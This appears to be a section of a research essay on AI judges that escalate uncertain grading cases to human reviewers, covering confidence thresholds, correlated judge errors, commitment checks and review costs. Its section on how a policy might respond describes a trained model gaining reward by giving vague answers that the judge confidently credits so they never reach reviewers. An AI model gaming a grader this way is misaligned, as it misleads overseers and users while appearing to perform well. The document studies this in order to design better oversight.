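When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, a web search may be enough. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let small open models grade factual answers without a reference answer. An unsure judge got three search results and tried again, and it abstained if it was still unsure. With errors limited to 20 per cent of accepted verdicts, searching raised the share of answers one judge could grade from 7 to 82 per cent on a set of real search-engine questions. With a limit of 5 per cent, no judge could grade more than 21 per cent of the answers in any question set.

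This may do little about vagueness. A search confirms that diplomats signed the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, which makes "in the seventeenth century" look more securely true. The threshold also depends on labels, which in the main experiments came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference. If that model marks an answer correct when it gives only the century, the error limit won't count accepting that answer as an error.

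Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict, without an explanation, and costs less than half a per cent as much as GPT-6. On 1,610 comparisons, the system escalated 31 per cent to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41 per cent of the cost. On two harder sets of questions, it matched GPT-6's accuracy only by escalating 74 per cent. An escalation threshold chosen for easy work can't be expected to suit hard work, and Li and colleagues recommend setting it with about 100 labelled cases from the task at hand.

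Miranda, Wang and colleagues applied routing to preference data in *Hybrid Preferences*. They trained a model to choose which pairs people should label and which a language model should. Combining the two sources of labels produced better reward models than using either alone. The router uses features of the request and the two responses rather than the AI labeller's confidence, which is an advantage if the labeller is confident but wrong.

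### Confident about an unclear answer

An AI judge may be highly confident when it gives a vague answer too much credit. For example, it can correctly rate the answer "in the seventeenth century" as almost certainly true, yet give it credit that careful graders would refuse. The judge's confidence about the facts doesn't reveal this mistake, because the mistake is in how much credit the answer should earn.

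Li and colleagues found a similar weakness on prose without a reference answer, where every language-model judge they tested performed near chance yet was confident. Confidence was also a less reliable warning of errors when the worse answer was more elaborately written. In those cases, a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict 76 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent when the two answers were similar in style. If confidence were useless, the figure would be 50 per cent.

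A stronger judge still makes high-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold would miss. GPT-6 made fewer errors than JEV overall, but 25 to 41 per cent of its errors on comparisons had a confidence of at least 0.9, against 12 to 21 per cent of JEV's.

These experiments didn't test vague answers separately, so they make the difficulty plausible but don't measure it. There is also some evidence that judges express doubt about answers that don't need human review. Most of the answers that Feng and colleagues' graders said they couldn't judge were correct, so sending those to people would mostly use reviewers' time to confirm good answers.

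Training a model against a judge could make a guarantee fail without any visible change in the judge. Suppose that, among the verdicts it is confident enough to give, the judge agrees with people on 90 per cent of clear answers and 40 per cent of unclear ones. If 5 per cent of those answers are unclear, overall agreement is 87.5 per cent, above an 85 per cent target. If training raises the unclear share to 30 per cent, agreement falls to 75 per cent, but the judge is as confident as before and sends no more answers to people. Jung and colleagues checked that their guarantee held for answers from models absent from the labelled sample, but none of those models had been trained against the judge.

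A separate threshold for unclear answers would help, but setting one requires enough labelled examples. If 5 per cent of 500 labelled cases are unclear, only 25 are available, and three disagreements among them would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 25 per cent. Someone would have to collect more unclear answers on purpose. They could also be useful in Jung and colleagues' method, where some example verdicts could show people rejecting vague answers. This might make the simulated annotators disagree, but nobody seems to have tried it.

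### Other reasons to escalate

Disagreement between judges is the most common alternative, but judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled every item. The value of a panel depends on $\bar\phi$, the average correlation between two judges' errors:

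$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Nine judges were therefore worth about two independent ones. Of 1,000 items, the panel was unanimous on 319, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Escalating every item with any disagreement would have caught 251 of the majority vote's 280 errors, which is a good result, but it would have sent 681 items to people. (Kohli chose many items on which people themselves differ, so an ordinary task should produce less disagreement.)

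When one judge is confidently wrong, other judges seem especially likely to make the same error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of another model's 84 confident errors. If judges are generous to vague answers for the same reason, they will agree, and a panel that escalates only disagreements will not send those answers to people.

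Another version needs only one judge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends it to the people who write the policy if the verdicts conflict. This should catch answers whose grade depends on whether the instructions say "correct" or "complete", but it will miss answers that the judge grades too generously under every wording.

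Unlike the judge, a commitment check tests whether the answer takes a position at all. It could use a method proposed in *SoK*, in which a judge quotes the passage that earns each point and a program confirms that the passage is in the answer. For the Westphalia question, a second model would have to quote the words that state a year. "Historians discuss several dates" doesn't state one, so that answer would go to a person however confident the judge was. As *SoK* acknowledges, the program can only confirm that a quotation exists, so the second model still has to recognise that "in the seventeenth century" is not a year. *SoK* also recommends escalating contradictory answers, criteria the judge couldn't apply and scores near the pass mark, whatever the judge's confidence.

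Sometimes the simplest course is to ask the model what it meant before grading its answer. If it said "in the seventeenth century", the follow-up could be "Which year?" The model might then say 1648, give a wrong year, admit that it doesn't know or stay vague, and each of those replies is easier to grade than the original. This takes seconds and uses no human time. The follow-up question must not reveal the answer, though, and a correct reply to it shouldn't earn full credit. Challen and Zilles's automated examiner often gave students the same credit for facts they revealed only under questioning, which made it pointless to volunteer them. A user who asks once and gets only the century is also less well served than one who gets the year. A fair score would grade the reply like any other answer, with the same penalties, and deduct something because a follow-up was needed. Putting the question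 to a copy of the model that hasn't seen the grading, as in cross-examination, would make it harder for the model to tailor its reply.

| Trigger | Escalates when | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's confidence | it falls below a threshold | vague answers the judge is sure about |
| Disagreement | judges give different verdicts | generosity the judges share |
| Reworded rule | the verdict changes with the wording | generosity under every wording |
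| Commitment check | no passage answers the question | definite but wrong answers |
| Clarification | the follow-up is still unclear | a wrong answer the judge can't recognise |

### Whether people notice evasion

Escalation assumes that people grade unclear answers better than AI judges do, but people don't always notice when an answer is evasive. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Todd Rogers and Michael Norton reported four experiments on dodged questions. Listeners often failed to notice when a speaker answered a similar question instead of the one asked, and they didn't think any less of the speaker. They even preferred a speaker who answered a similar question fluently over one who answered the right question haltingly. Rogers and Norton think this happens because listeners are usually deciding whether they like the speaker, not whether the reply is relevant.

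In the same experiments, listeners caught more dodges when the researchers told them to judge relevance, and when the question stayed in view during the answer. A reviewer reading text can look back at the question, so dodges should be easier to catch than in a debate. It still seems sensible to show the question beside the answer and to ask reviewers "Does this answer the question?" before asking how good the answer is.

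People can be better than AI judges at assessing vague answers. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose vague answers less often than the models did. But people can also be more generous than AI judges to underspecified answers, as in the fire-safety study, *Beyond Case Law*. The reviewers in both studies were researchers on the project. A reviewer with three minutes per case and a long queue may not match the careful graders who define $h$.

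Showing reviewers the judge's verdict probably makes their grading worse. *SoK* cites research in which second examiners drifted towards a grade they had already seen, and it recommends that examiners form their own view first. It also notes that no one has tested whether examiners would catch a confidently wrong grade from a machine. The verdict's influence matters more for escalated vague answers than for most others, because the judge's written reasons can supply an interpretation that makes a vague answer look acceptable.

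People can rule on disputed cases without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. Li and colleagues had people do this for 69 disputes between JEV and GPT-6, mostly about hard questions with objective answers. The people agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. But human rulings aren't necessarily right. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a stronger model regraded 40 proofs on which people and three AI judges had disagreed, without access to any earlier grade. Its grade matched the judges' on 18.

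A single reviewer's judgments are also noisy. *SoK* describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent grading, a single professor's grades rated 0.58 and the average of all 17 professors' grades rated 0.96. The standard formula linking those two figures gives about 0.81 for three professors. Three reviewers per case would therefore be much more consistent than one, but would cost three times as much.

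### Cases with no single right verdict

Some cases go to people because the rule allows more than one reasonable verdict, which Guerdan and colleagues call rating indeterminacy. In those cases, a single human verdict hides the ambiguity without resolving it.

If ten people grade "in the seventeenth century" and six vote to credit it, the vote alone doesn't show why they split. Six may be sure it deserves credit and four sure it doesn't, which is a real dispute. Or all ten may think either verdict is defensible and have simply picked one, which means the rule is incomplete. Letting reviewers tick every verdict they would accept distinguishes the two cases. For testing judges, *SoK* similarly recommends accepting a set of grades where several are defensible.

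Pooling people's votes can also make an AI judge look better than it is. The average of several people's ratings is steadier than any one person's, so a judge may agree with the average more closely than the people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested judges on descriptions of computer code and found that, when the human raters disagreed, comparisons with pooled labels often made the judges appear to match or surpass people.

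Automated judges tend to decide uncertain cases without flagging them as uncertain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to find library books containing "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer makes it look clear-cut. They add that agreement among judges would not be reassuring, since it could make it seem that only one reading was ever reasonable.

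A scoring form with no middle grade can force a judge to round uncertain cases up or down. In the study of mathematical proofs, the AI judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and 6 counted as a pass. They passed 45 proofs that people had failed, and 32 of those had human grades of 4 or 5. A judge that found a proof mostly right but incomplete had to round to 1 or 6. Those 32 passes look like benefit of the doubt, and part of the cause was the lack of a middle grade. A middle grade that sent proofs to people for review would have shown them which ones were uncertain.

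Jung and colleagues' system abstains more often where people differ. On the cases it judged, an average of 90 per cent of human annotators chose the majority verdict, compared with 82 per cent on those it declined. Where people disagree, a reviewer may help most by writing a clearer rule. With a rule such as "A century earns no credit when the question asks for a year", the judge could settle every later case of that kind without help.

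### How a policy might respond

If a policy is trained on these rewards, the reward for escalated answers becomes part of its incentive. The escalation experiments graded finished answers rather than training a policy, so this example is hypothetical. On a hard question, the policy can either guess or give a vague answer. The guess has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and the judge always grades it correctly. The system escalates vague answers half the time. The judge credits 40 per cent of the vague answers it keeps, while careful reviewers credit 20 per cent. In the last column, the policy knows a correct but unusual answer to a question, and the system also escalates that answer half the time.

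| What an escalated answer earns | Guess | Vague answer | Correct but unusual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a flat 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| the reviewers' verdict | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| a penalty of 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

If an escalated answer earns more reward than a failed one regardless of its merit, the policy gains by confusing the judge. If it earns less, the policy no longer gains by being vague, but it also does better by guessing something familiar than by giving a correct answer too unusual for the judge to score confidently. The reward ranks vague answers, familiar guesses and unusual correct answers sensibly only if it follows the reviewers' verdict on escalated cases.

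Dropping escalated answers from training can let bad answers go unpenalised. Under GRPO, a dropped answer has no effect on the policy, as if its advantage were zero. In the earlier group of eight Westphalia answers, each failed answer had an advantage of −0.77, so escalating and dropping one would have removed its penalty. Leaving escalated cases out of a benchmark can similarly inflate a model's score. A model with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones scores 60 per cent, but if the judge escalates 30 of the wrong ones and they are left out, it scores 86 per cent.

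Even if reviewers' verdicts are used as the reward on escalated answers, training favours vague phrases that the judge confidently credits, because answers with those phrases never reach a reviewer. The escalation rate could then fall while the answers got worse.

### What forty hours of review buys

If a judge escalates 8 per cent of 10,000 outputs and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews will take 40 hours (800 × 3 = 2,400 minutes). Reviewing all 10,000 would take 500 hours.

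People may need to review more than 8 per cent of cases. At the coverage Jung and colleagues reached, they would have to review between 21 and 44 per cent, which would take 105 to 222 hours. In a calculus exam that *SoK* mentions, about 70 per cent of items had to go to people before the grading was as accurate as human grading. Training would require even more review time. A run of 450 steps with 256 answers per step produces 115,200 answers. Reviewing 8 per cent of them would take 461 hours, and training would have to wait for the scores.

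Routing uncertain cases to people corrects individual verdicts, which an adjusted pass rate doesn't do. It also spares people the thousands of easy cases and shows gaps in the rubric to someone who can fill them.

Escalating the verdicts the judge is least confident about may select the wrong cases for this bias. Suppose the judge makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 outputs, of which 600 are ordinary mistakes and 400 are vague answers that it wrongly credited. The 800 escalated cases include 60 per cent of the ordinary mistakes but only 10 per cent of the wrongly credited vague answers, because the judge was sure about the rest. If reviewers correct every error they see, accuracy rises from 90 to 94 per cent. But the share of errors that favour vagueness also rises, from 40 per cent to 60 per cent (360 of the remaining 600), and training a policy on those verdicts would still reward vague answers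 well.

Reviewing a random 200 of the 9,200 cases that the judge kept would take ten more hours and turn up about eight of the 360 vague answers among them, enough to reveal the problem but not to fix it. Srivastav and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with instructions to look for vagueness. A commitment check as accurate as theirs would find about 277 of the 360 and raise some 44 false alarms, and reviewing all of those would take 16 hours. Real answers would probably be harder to sort than the ones in that test, but a developer worried about vagueness would do better to add this check before lowering the confidence threshold.
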